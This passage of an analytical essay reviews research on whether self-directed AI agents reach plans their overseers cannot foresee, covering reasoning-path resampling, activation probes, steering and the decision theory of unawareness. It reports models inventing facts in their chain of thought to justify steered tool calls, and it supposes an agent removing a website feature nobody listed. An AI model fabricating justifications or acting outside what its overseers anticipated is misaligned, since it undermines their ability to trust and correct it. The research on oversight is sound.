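Zhai and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does extend what agents can do once they use tools. Their agent answered questions by searching ten paragraphs, two of which held the relevant facts. They compared three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, one rewarded for correct answers on 200 practice questions, and one trained to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Each version then had 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions, with up to five rounds per attempt. In these questions, the second search depended on the first.

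The version with reinforcement learning solved 81 of the 100 questions, the base model 77 and the imitator 73. The reinforcement learning version solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. This difference is very small. If each of those six questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The same two versions were also tested without tools on 100 mathematics problems they had not been trained on. They differed on six, with each solving three that the other missed. Failing a question 64 times also doesn't establish that it is beyond the base model, since a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 64 times in a row more often than not.

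The model trained with reinforcement learning also scored slightly lower than the base model on a single attempt, 33.5% against 36.3%, and pulled ahead only as the number of attempts grew. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, and it would make sense if training had made the model somewhat less reliable but able to solve a wider range of problems. But Zhai and colleagues attribute the change to training having reweighted strategies that the base model already had.

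The comparison with imitation is more informative. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved, though both had trained on the same 200 questions. Over 64 attempts at a question, the base model tried 40 different sequences of searches on average, the model trained with reinforcement learning 45, and the imitator only 15. The model therefore kept its range when it learned by finding its own routes, but lost most of it when it learned by copying an expert's. This supports premise 2, but an overseer might still get the same answers from a fixed procedure, which the experiment didn't test. Neither the base model nor the version with reinforcement learning gained much from more than two rounds, and two searches in a row are easy to write down in advance.

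### Countdown, where a program can list every solution

Pass@k gives full marks for one success, so a model that always finds the same solution scores the same as one that finds fifty different ones. Since premise 2 is about plans, the number of different solutions also matters. For most tasks nobody can list every solution, but a program can for the number game Countdown. The player must reach a target from three or four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each number exactly once. From 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, both 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 make 24.

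Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used a program to list every solution to 150 such problems, counting reorderings of the same solution as one. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on other Countdown problems, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and saved copies during training. Each copy then attempted each of the 150 problems 320 times. Solution coverage is the share of all valid solutions found in those attempts.

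| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Training at first widened the range of solutions. Coverage more than tripled by step 50, though some of this gain came from learning the format, since the base model had written fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid one. From step 50 to step 275, accuracy (pass@1) rose from 0.051 to 0.285, while coverage fell from 0.337 to 0.111. (Zhou and Li describe the rise in pass@1 as more than fiftyfold, but the figures in their table give about 5.6-fold.) In a separate run with GRPO, pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429 and coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

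Some of the fall came from 33 problems that the step-50 copy solved and the step-275 copy did not. The step-275 copy still failed them when Zhou and Li raised the limit to 2,048 attempts. Coverage also fell from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 problems that both copies could solve. Within 320 attempts, the step-275 copy solved no problem that the step-50 copy had missed.

The model may have stopped producing the missing solutions because it could no longer do the arithmetic, or because it no longer started them. Zhou and Li measured the probability that each copy of the model assigned to the text of valid solutions. Between steps 25 and 275, the probability per token fell by a factor of about 90 in the part up to the first operation and by a factor of only 1.3 in the rest, so the model had mostly stopped making certain first moves.

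Zhou and Li then supplied the first move, giving the step-275 copy only a number and an operation, such as "4 ×". This raised the rate at which it completed a solution with that beginning from 1.8% to 21.2%. They estimated that blind choices after the first move would have succeeded about 7% of the time. The step-50 copy, given first moves in the same way, succeeded 11.3% of the time, so training had made the model better at finishing solutions that it no longer started. In 28 cases, the step-50 copy had used a first move that the step-275 copy never made in 320 attempts. When given these moves, the step-275 copy completed a matching solution 52.9% of the time.

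An overseer who had watched 320 attempts could reasonably have thought those solutions were out of reach, but adding two symbols to the prompt produced them about half the time. The solutions an agent can reach therefore depend on what it reads. An agent like the one investigating the slow website reads logs and code that nobody selected for it, so the next file it opens could contain the equivalent of "4 ×".

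Zhou and Li also ran a test that goes against premise 2. Under the same token limit, they divided the step-275 copy's attempts evenly among all the first moves that their program had shown could lead to a solution. This imposed schedule raised coverage by 7.7 percentage points compared with letting the model choose its own first moves, although it depended on the program having already identified which moves could work. At step 50, when the model still varied its first moves, the schedule gave no significant advantage. Asking the step-275 copy for a different method raised coverage by only 1.4 points, which might have been chance.

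Other kinds of training kept the range wide. A model that imitated several solutions to each Countdown problem reached a coverage of 0.709 with a pass@1 of 0.333. Coverage rose from 0.471 to 0.766 as the number of examples per problem increased from one to eight. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhai and colleagues, where the model trained by imitation lost range, probably because it had seen one expert route per question.

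Experiments by Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) support that explanation. They trained models to imitate routes through a branching graph in which nothing at the fork indicated the right branch. The models became very confident at the fork whether they were right or wrong, and pass@k at large k first rose and then fell. This didn't happen when the examples gave the same routes backwards from the target, which removed the fork. They also trained models on word problems, with half of the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. Models kept much more of their range when they saw both kinds of solution to every problem than when they saw one kind per problem.

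Reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow the range of solutions a model finds. In the OLMo-3 series, where it came after two other stages of training, Zhou and Li found that it raised pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, with only a small loss of variety in the first calculation. Two models can therefore be equally free to choose their own steps but find very different numbers of solutions.

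All these figures count only valid solutions. A wrong answer is also a plan if the agent settles on it, and neither pass@k nor solution coverage measures how many different wrong answers an agent can reach.

### Fixed workflows and agents on the same budget

The most direct test of premise 2 compares a fixed procedure with a self-directed agent that has the same models and budget. Meta's experiment included no fixed procedure, but *FutureWeaver* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this test. Its fixed procedures were workflows from ADAS and AFlow, two methods that search for a good workflow beforehand and then freeze it. Its self-directed agent used ReAct, a common design in which a model reasons, acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. Every system had the same spending limit per question.

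With Claude models, the agent scored 35.8% on GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and other tools, while the fixed workflows scored 11.7% and 13.0%. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests finding obscure facts in a large set of documents, the agent scored about 24% and the workflows about 6%. But on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, the workflows scored 46.8% and 46.1%, slightly ahead of the agent's 45.8%. The pattern was the same with the open model Qwen3-32B, though scores were lower.

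Jung and colleagues explain that the search questions need very different sequences of steps, so a workflow tuned to suit all of them becomes a generic routine. By contrast, a model can write most BigCodeBench functions in one go. This is what one would expect from the count of 100,000 sequences.

The systems had the same spending limit but didn't spend the same amount. When the limit on GAIA rose from 20 to 50 cents per question, the workflows had no way to use the extra money, so their scores didn't change. The basic agent's score didn't change either. A fixed procedure that used its whole allowance, say by always running a dozen searches, might do better than the workflows, although it would have more than 20 points to make up. The scores also come from single runs, so they don't show what the workflows might reach in 100 attempts.

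Repeated independent attempts can outperform an agent on tasks that need no outside information. In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) compared the two approaches on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Independent attempts did better at the same cost and with the same number of model calls. A contest problem contains everything the solver needs, so an agent has less to discover that would change its next step. As with voting, though, only the outer procedure is fixed, and the model still chooses its reasoning within each attempt.

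Results on document search are more mixed. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compares a fixed pipeline, which finds documents and passes the best ones to a language model, with an agent that decides when and how to search. The agent was better at working out what users wanted in well-defined subject areas, and at rewording their queries. The pipeline was better at picking out the most relevant documents and more reliable in broad or noisy areas, although flexibility might seem most useful there. The agent also cost up to 3.6 times as much, so a comparison at equal cost would probably have favoured the pipeline more.

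Some of the best results come from systems that build their own structure during the run. In *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026), a study of workflows for teams of agents, the system creates and improves a workflow while it works on the task, rather than following one fixed in advance. With the same number of turns, it beat a single agent by 7% to 12% on five models. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to decide when to split a search into parallel threads. The trained model did better than models that wrote the whole search as a single chain with the same limit on context, the amount of text a model can process at once, though several threads can add up to more computation in total.

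Premise 2 therefore holds only in a restricted form. With a limited budget of attempts and rounds, a self-directed agent can reach plans that a fixed procedure with the same budget is likely to miss, provided that the right sequence of steps varies between cases and early results help to identify it. The best evidence is the gap on GAIA and BrowseComp-Plus. The premise doesn't hold for every task, and it doesn't imply that a self-directed agent will find a wider variety of solutions to any given problem. The agent may also miss plans that a fixed procedure would have found, as the step-275 copy did in Countdown. The conclusion that self-direction enlarges the set of unforeseeable plans requires the gains to outnumber such losses, which premise 2 alone doesn't guarantee.

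## How far the path taken decides the plan

Premise 3 is that the plan an agent settles on depends on its reasoning path. This could be false even for an agent that chooses every step itself. A model might settle on an answer as soon as it reads the question, then write forty steps that lead up to it. Not knowing the path would then matter little to an overseer, who could ask for the answer without the steps.

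A model can also settle on its answer early in a run without giving the same answer in every run. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the current British head of state. If it begins by writing that the year is 2021, it will almost certainly answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. Here the first few words of the path decide the answer. Evidence that the later steps of a chain don't affect the answer therefore doesn't refute premise 3. The premise fails only where the model would have reached the same answer whatever path it took.

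### Cutting a chain and letting it run again

Researchers can test this by resampling, a method that Bigelow and colleagues introduced in its token-by-token form with GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. It works like this:

1. The model answers a question once, and the researchers keep the full text.
2. They cut the text at some point and have the model continue from there many times.
3. They record the final answer of each continuation.
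4. They move the cut one step further along, repeat the process, and compare the two sets of answers.

If the answers are divided the same way before and after a step, the step made no difference. A step is a fork if it changes the division sharply, for example by raising one answer's share from 40% to 95%.

Bigelow and colleagues cut off a model's response at each token in turn and had the model continue from there, also trying the other tokens it was likely to have picked at that point. On one question, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when nearly all the continuations switched to a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some of these shifts came at words that obviously matter, such as a year, but others came at punctuation marks or at the choice between "that" and "who", where an overseer reading the text would have no reason to expect one.

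Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied the method to whole sentences. They used a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and 20 chains of thought, which averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else in its place. They ignored cases where the replacement meant much the same as the original. They then measured how far apart the two sets of answers were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

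D = Σ p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where p(a) is the share of continuations that give answer a without the sentence, q(a) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose that 30% of continuations are correct without the sentence and 80% with it, and that the rest all give the same wrong answer. Then D is about 0.58. If the sentence changes nothing, D is 0.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older test, in which researchers stop the model partway through its reasoning and force it to answer at once, ranks calculations highest because the answer changes when a result appears. But once the model has written "let me convert this to decimal first", it will probably do the conversion in every continuation, so resampling attributes the influence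 to the plan that made the calculation likely.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, using four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. A chain of reasoning that never rechecks the first calculation gets the problem wrong.

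Bogdan and colleagues deliberately chose problems on which the model's answer varies between runs. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked ten difficult ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Because of this selection, the study is good evidence about which steps matter, but not about how often the path decides the answer.

### The first word and the altered step

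A single word at the start can determine how a model reasons. Nguyen and colleagues studied small models trained both on examples that work straight through a problem and on examples that stop to check and backtrack. When they made a model begin with "Okay" or "Alright", it consistently backtracked, wrote much more, and did better on mathematics benchmarks. Openings such as "To" led to short, direct solutions.

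The models were poor at choosing between these modes. When asked for 6 + 3 in base 7 (the answer is 12), they usually worked straight through, although making them start with "Okay" improved performance on such questions by up to 60%. On questions such as the capital of France, they tended to reason at length, which made them do worse. The opening influenced everything after it, as the first moves did in Countdown, and the model's choice of opening had little to do with the problem.

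Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a mistake during reasoning affects the answer. They took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school-level problems), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Within BIG-Bench Hard, the rate ranged from 16.2% on detecting sarcasm to 96.8% on naming geometric shapes.

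They had altered numbers in GSM8K and statements in the other two, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. When they altered numbers in the multistep arithmetic of BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% of cases went wrong. So the same kind of mistake was about 16 times as likely to change the answer when the task was harder for the model. In GSM8K the model usually wrote the right result despite the altered number.

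A model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1 followed the altered steps less often than the other models did. One would hope for this from a competent agent, because the better it is at noticing its mistakes, the less its plan depends on any one of them.

### Chains that continue after the answer

Much of what reasoning models write seems to make no difference to their answers. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured this with four models, including the full DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters. They cut off each correct chain of reasoning after one step, then two, and so on, and forced the model to answer each time. The critical prefix is the smallest number of steps after which the forced answer is correct. A chain of N steps with a critical prefix of k has a redundancy of 1 − k/N.

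Each of the four models was tested on two sets of mathematics problems, giving eight combinations. The median critical prefix was one step in six combinations, two steps in another and five steps in the last. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In one of DeepSeek-R1's chains, the first of 86 steps contained what was needed for the answer. The other 85 derived it again in different ways, expressed doubts about the notation, and returned to the starting point.

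Training may explain this. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, another attempt can raise the chance of success and never lowers the reward. Zhai, Yan and colleagues prove that in a simple model of this, no strategy with a finite average length is optimal. In practice, the limit on how much text a model can process keeps the reasoning chains finite.

However, medians don't show what happens on hard problems. The table gives the average critical prefix, in steps, at three difficulty levels of the MATH-500 benchmark.

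| Difficulty | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-7B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Level 3 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| Level 5 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 30.5 |

At the hardest level, the models needed 16 to 32 steps on average before they could give the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 needed all 45 of its steps on one number-theory problem.

A different language model, GPT-4o-mini, needed more of the chain than the original model did. When GPT-4o-mini had to work out the answer from the same opening steps, the redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. An overseer who reads the first step of a chain is in a similar position.

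The study is weaker evidence about premise 3 than the one-step medians suggest. It counted only correct chains, and each problem has one correct answer, so all the chains counted for a given problem had to end in the same answer. The study shows that the model could often have stopped sooner, but finding out whether different openings would have led to different answers requires resampling.

A correct forced answer might also be a lucky guess that the model later abandons. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the model being able to give the correct answer if asked and that answer staying correct at every later point. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), which covers models of up to 8 billion parameters, reports that in mathematics a model rarely loses a correct answer once it has one, and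 that the losses are concentrated in a few problems.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically make several passing guesses and then switch to a stable answer, often in a single step and well before the end of the reasoning chain. The steps after the switch left the answer's probability unchanged, so any effect the path has on the answer comes before the switch. Stopping at the switch shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

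### What a linear probe can show

All the tests so far look at text. Researchers can also look inside the model. At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from this list. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

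probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Here the x's are the activations and the w's are the weights. Researchers choose the weights that work best on examples whose outcome they know, then test the probe on new examples. To predict a quantity, such as a length, they use the weighted sum itself.

If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information in an easily extracted form. This doesn't show that the model uses the information or has made a decision. For instance, when a prompt offers no tools, both a probe and a person reading the prompt could predict with near certainty that the model won't call one.

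Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, used probes to predict how many reasoning tokens a model would write, based only on its activations after reading a mathematics question. The predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the actual number, for models ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Harder questions shifted the activations in one particular direction. Pushing the activations further in that direction made the model reason for longer, while pushing them back shortened its reasoning and generally lowered its accuracy. So a self-directed agent's stopping point is partly predictable before it starts, but an overseer who knows that a chain of reasoning will be about 4,000 tokens long still doesn't know what answer it will reach.

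Probes can sometimes predict the action too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool or reply without one. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random case where the model called a tool higher than a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Before the model had written any reasoning tokens, the score was above 0.9 in all four combinations of two models and two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of them.

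The score dropped about 5% of the way through the chain, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the chain matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases. The reasoning may have changed the decision in the remaining minority.

The researchers used steering to test whether the early signal affects what the model does. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activations of the no-tool cases from those of the tool cases, then added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran. This flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. A direction taken from an unrelated task flipped no decisions.

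In one case, a user typed "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In one set of tests, two other language models gave the same classification to 58 cases where steering had flipped the decision to calling a tool. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts or intentions in its chain of thought to justify the call.

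The steering experiment is weaker evidence for an early decision than it looks. The researchers took the direction from activations before the chain, but they kept applying it while the model was writing. So a flip shows that the direction influences the decision, but not that the model had decided before it started writing. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, can run without reasoning. On one benchmark, the strongest push towards a tool flipped 62% of its decisions with reasoning and 29% without. This suggests that the steering worked partly through the chain, and so that the chain influences the decision.

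### Whether a readable answer is a decision

A different kind of decision gave nearly the opposite result. In *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), Qwen3-8B followed group conversations and decided at each point whether to speak. Before the model started reasoning, a probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A predictor that used only the text of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. The probe's score stayed near this baseline for most of the reasoning chain, then rose sharply to 0.976 at the end.

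Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, and with the same probing method they could read its decision from the prompt with a score of 0.997. The low score for the reasoning model is therefore unlikely to be a fault of the method.

The high score at the end is harder to interpret, because by then the model has written down its reasons and the probe may just be detecting them. Mendi and Bent therefore tested the decisions directly. Without reasoning, the original model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have kept quiet, compared with 23.2% with reasoning. Much of this difference came from having a chain, whatever its content, since cutting the chain short or replacing it with neutral filler pushed the model back towards speaking. The content also had a modest but reliable effect, as keeping the first half of the real chain led to decisions closer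 to those of the full chain than filler alone did.

The tool study and the speaking study may both be right. The request and the list of tools often make it clear whether a tool is needed, while deciding whether to interrupt a conversation takes more judgement. The tool study's main results also lack a comparison with a text-only predictor, so it is hard to tell how much of the early signal reflects a decision and how much reflects only the question.

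Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may appear to have found a model's final answer when it has only found the next word. A model that weighs several candidate answers has to write their names, so its activations must contain each name just before the model writes it.

Two probes were trained on the same activations, taken just before a model named a wrong candidate in a made-up reasoning task. One predicted the candidate the model was about to name, and the other predicted its final answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. The second was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance. The probe still couldn't predict the final answer sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in the conclusion, but one token before, it was right 85.7% of the time.

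Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to this pattern. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, their probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer but by only 23 for the next option mentioned. It predicted the final answer well above the baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from those in the first experiment, so Han and colleagues can't tell which difference reversed the result.

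In an exploratory test, the researchers also swapped activations within a chain to make the model name a different candidate next. It did so in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. The task has one correct answer and the model almost always finds it, so the order in which it mentions candidates rarely affects the result.

### Where the path decides

How far the path decides the plan depends most clearly on how hard the task is for the particular model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the reasoning chains of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, in three ways. They used a probe that combines activations from many tokens (an ordinary linear probe did no better than chance), forced the models to answer early, and had another model read the chain so far. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers revealed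 the final answer almost from the start, well before the model reading the chain could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the reasoning went on.

Model size also mattered. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could decode DeepSeek-R1's answer early on, but for a related model with 1.5 billion parameters it was near chance at the start and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. A large model may have memorized an answer that a small model has to work out. As models improve, premise 3 will probably stop applying to many tasks where it holds now and start applying to harder tasks that models can't yet do.

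For recall questions and school arithmetic, the path usually makes little difference. It matters much more when a problem takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, and most of all when the model solves the problem in some runs but not in others.

Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's best. Nearly all the tasks were short questions with one right answer or a choice between two actions, and none of the studies resampled an agent partway through hours of work. A more capable agent will tend to reach the same plan by any path when there is one right answer, but when several plans would work, it can succeed without its paths converging on the same one.

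Long tasks also involve information the agent doesn't have at the start. If a website is slow, no probe could find the cause in the agent's activations before the agent has opened the error log, unless the cause could already be guessed from the request. A competent agent might trace the fault to the same page whichever file it read first. But it could then rewrite the slow code, store the results for reuse or remove the feature, and its choice may well depend on what it read along the way.

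## What makes a plan unforeseeable

The engineers in charge of the website agent might try to foresee its plans by writing them down. If the site is slow, the agent could restart the server, rewrite the slow code or add memory. Suppose it removes a feature instead, and nobody had written that down. The engineers may have forgotten that this was possible, or they may never have known that the feature existed. An overseer can fail to foresee a plan in four ways, each harder to put right than the one before:

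1. A plan is undecided if the overseer has listed it but can't say whether the agent will choose it.
2. A plan is overlooked if the overseer could have listed it but didn't.
3. A plan is unimaginable if the overseer couldn't have thought of it.
4. A plan is unrecognisable if the overseer wouldn't believe it could work even after seeing it.

With an undecided plan, the overseer lacks only evidence about what the agent tends to do. The overseer would have listed an overlooked plan after a reminder or another hour's thought. Foreseeing an unimaginable plan requires an idea the overseer doesn't have, and foreseeing an unrecognisable one also requires an explanation of why it works. Only these last two kinds are unforeseeable in the strict sense, because the overseer had the means to list the others. In practice, though, an overlooked plan will catch the overseer just as unprepared.

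### Two Erdős problems

Before the ten-check program runs, the engineers don't know which of its 1,024 possible reports they will get, but they can prepare a response to every one.

A mathematical proof provides a good example of an overlooked plan. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a conjecture that Paul Erdős and two colleagues had made in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The model proved it in response to a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the proof used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to apply to this kind of question.

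Specialists had all started with the same few steps. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in heise online's *Creative solution*, says that they first moved the problem to a continuous setting, while the AI runs "consistently stayed in the discrete world" and used existing tools. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) write in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that mathematicians seem to have overlooked the method since a paper Erdős published in 1935. Another specialist, Jared Duker Lichtman, compared the method in Nature to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention".

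The disproof of the unit distance conjecture comes closer to an unimaginable plan. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for any fixed δ above zero, the maximum stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this with a construction that yields at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some such δ and infinitely many n. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, and the model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) admits to lacking the background in that branch to assess the disproof in detail, and a mathematician without that background could hardly have thought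 of it.

Yet the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem* points out that the model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored and written about. The difference was that it assumed Erdős was wrong and put in a great deal of effort. On this account, the profession as a whole overlooked the counterexample, even if many of its members could not have imagined it. So whether a plan is unforeseeable depends on who the overseer is and whom it can consult. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, likewise find no sharp line between lacking a concept and being absent-minded, and in both cases the possibility plays no part in the decision. Their example of a missing concept is the global greenhouse effect, which early industrialists did not have.

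### Cognitive uncontainability

Yudkowsky's example of an unrecognisable plan is an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century would have understood the idea of cooling a house by running river water over nearby surfaces. But, as Arbital explains, they wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution unless somebody ran the machine or described how it worked. A companion article, *Strong uncontainability*, adds that even someone who imagined the exact blueprint by chance wouldn't expect it to cool anything without knowing how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can power a compressor. A complete list of possible machines therefore wouldn't have helped them.

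Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't effectively imagine or search its options there. He calls it strongly uncontainable if they also might not recognise its solution when told about it in advance (Arbital, *Advanced agent properties*).

A beginner at chess may also fail to recognise a winning move, but the beginner knows all the rules, so enough calculation would show that the move wins. The eleventh-century householder needed facts about the world, which calculation alone couldn't supply. A mathematical proof differs from both because it contains the reasons why it works. Lichtman described GPT-5.4 Pro's original proof as poorly written, and one expert called the unit distance construction "intimidating", but mathematicians could still check both and recognise that they worked.

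There are arguments on both sides about whether advanced AI will come up with plans that people today wouldn't recognise. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past ways of exploiting it often came as a surprise. People in the tenth century couldn't have worked out the limits of twentieth-century technology, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws of nature. On the other hand, some domains are well understood. For example, chemists can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

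An agent that is less competent overall than its overseer might still be uncontainable if it searches in places that people find hard to handle. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm that produced a clock circuit by using transistors to form a radio. Such an algorithm repeatedly varies its designs, tests them and keeps the best. It doesn't understand electronics, but it tries arrangements that an engineer would never bother to draw.

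### Why a missing plan has no probability

Economists and decision theorists call this problem unawareness. An ordinary probability model starts with a set of states, each of which fully describes one way things might turn out, and their probabilities add up to 1. If the engineers assign 50% to restarting the server, 30% to rewriting the code and 20% to adding memory, no probability is left for removing the feature. When the agent removes it, the usual rule for learning from evidence can't help them, because it only moves probability between states already in the set.

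Being unaware of an event is different from giving it a probability of zero. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), anyone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its opposite. The engineers had never considered whether the feature would be removed, so they had neither ruled out its removal nor predicted that it would stay.

One might try to keep the ordinary model and simply add that the engineers are unaware of some of its events. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that this fails. Their example is a man who is having a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he wants. They make three assumptions about him:

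- He doesn't know that the regulations forbid the driveway, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
- He can't know that he is unaware of this particular possibility, since knowing that would make him aware of it.
- He is unaware of being unaware of it.

Call the fact that he is unaware of the possibility F. He is unaware of F, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know F. But nobody can ever know such a fact about himself, so "he doesn't know F" is true in every state. There is therefore something true in every state that he doesn't know. With E for the forbidden driveway, U for being unaware, K for knowing, ¬ for "not" and Ω for the set of all states, the proof is one line:

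U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω)

Standard models assume that people know whatever is true in every state. This makes ¬K(Ω) empty, and therefore U(E) too, so nobody is ever unaware of anything.

Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to these models' use of states to describe both how the world might be and what the person thinks possible. They suggest giving the person separate, simpler states in which some statements are neither true nor false. An economist studying the engineers could then include the removed feature in the model of the world but leave it out of the engineers' states.

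In *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), de Canson defends keeping the ordinary model and adding a catch-all, "something other than what I have thought of". Someone who has never heard of short stories might think that a wrapped book is a novel, a collection of poems, or something else. Learning about short stories then splits the catch-all into finer parts, and the full set of possibilities stays the same. Critics object that there is no sensible way to choose a probability for the catch-all, but de Canson rejects this. For an overseer, the bigger difficulty is that it can't test a 10% probability of "something else" in the way that the engineers can check whether restarting the server would lose customers' data.

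### Knowing that a list is incomplete

A vague description of a possible outcome can still improve a decision. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, consider two medicines, each of which may succeed, fail or have some effect that nobody can yet describe. A patient could fully describe only four of the nine possible combinations, but can have a view about how likely the other five are and how much to fear them.

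Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, turn this into a formula. A decision maker gives each action a probability of surprise, ξ, and gives surprises an average worth, v*. If we leave out the later consequences of what the decision maker learns, the action is worth

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its expected worth if there is no surprise)

One of their examples is a governor in colonial India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. According to his model, the outcome is worth −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. He introduces the bounty, people start breeding cobras, some of the snakes escape, and the outcome is −5. The governor was certain of his model. Suppose instead that he had thought the bounty, and only the bounty, could lead to a surprise, worth −10 on average. He would then have rejected the bounty if he had put the probability of a surprise above one in nine, even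 if snake breeding had never occurred to him.

The estimate of ξ has to come from experience. Steele and Stefánsson observe that people learn to recognize when they are likely to become aware of something new, although they can't predict what it will be. If four of the website agent's last fifty plans weren't on the engineers' list, the engineers have some reason to expect a similar rate on similar tasks. According to *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, chess engines similarly estimate how much they may have missed and use this to decide when to stop evaluating moves.

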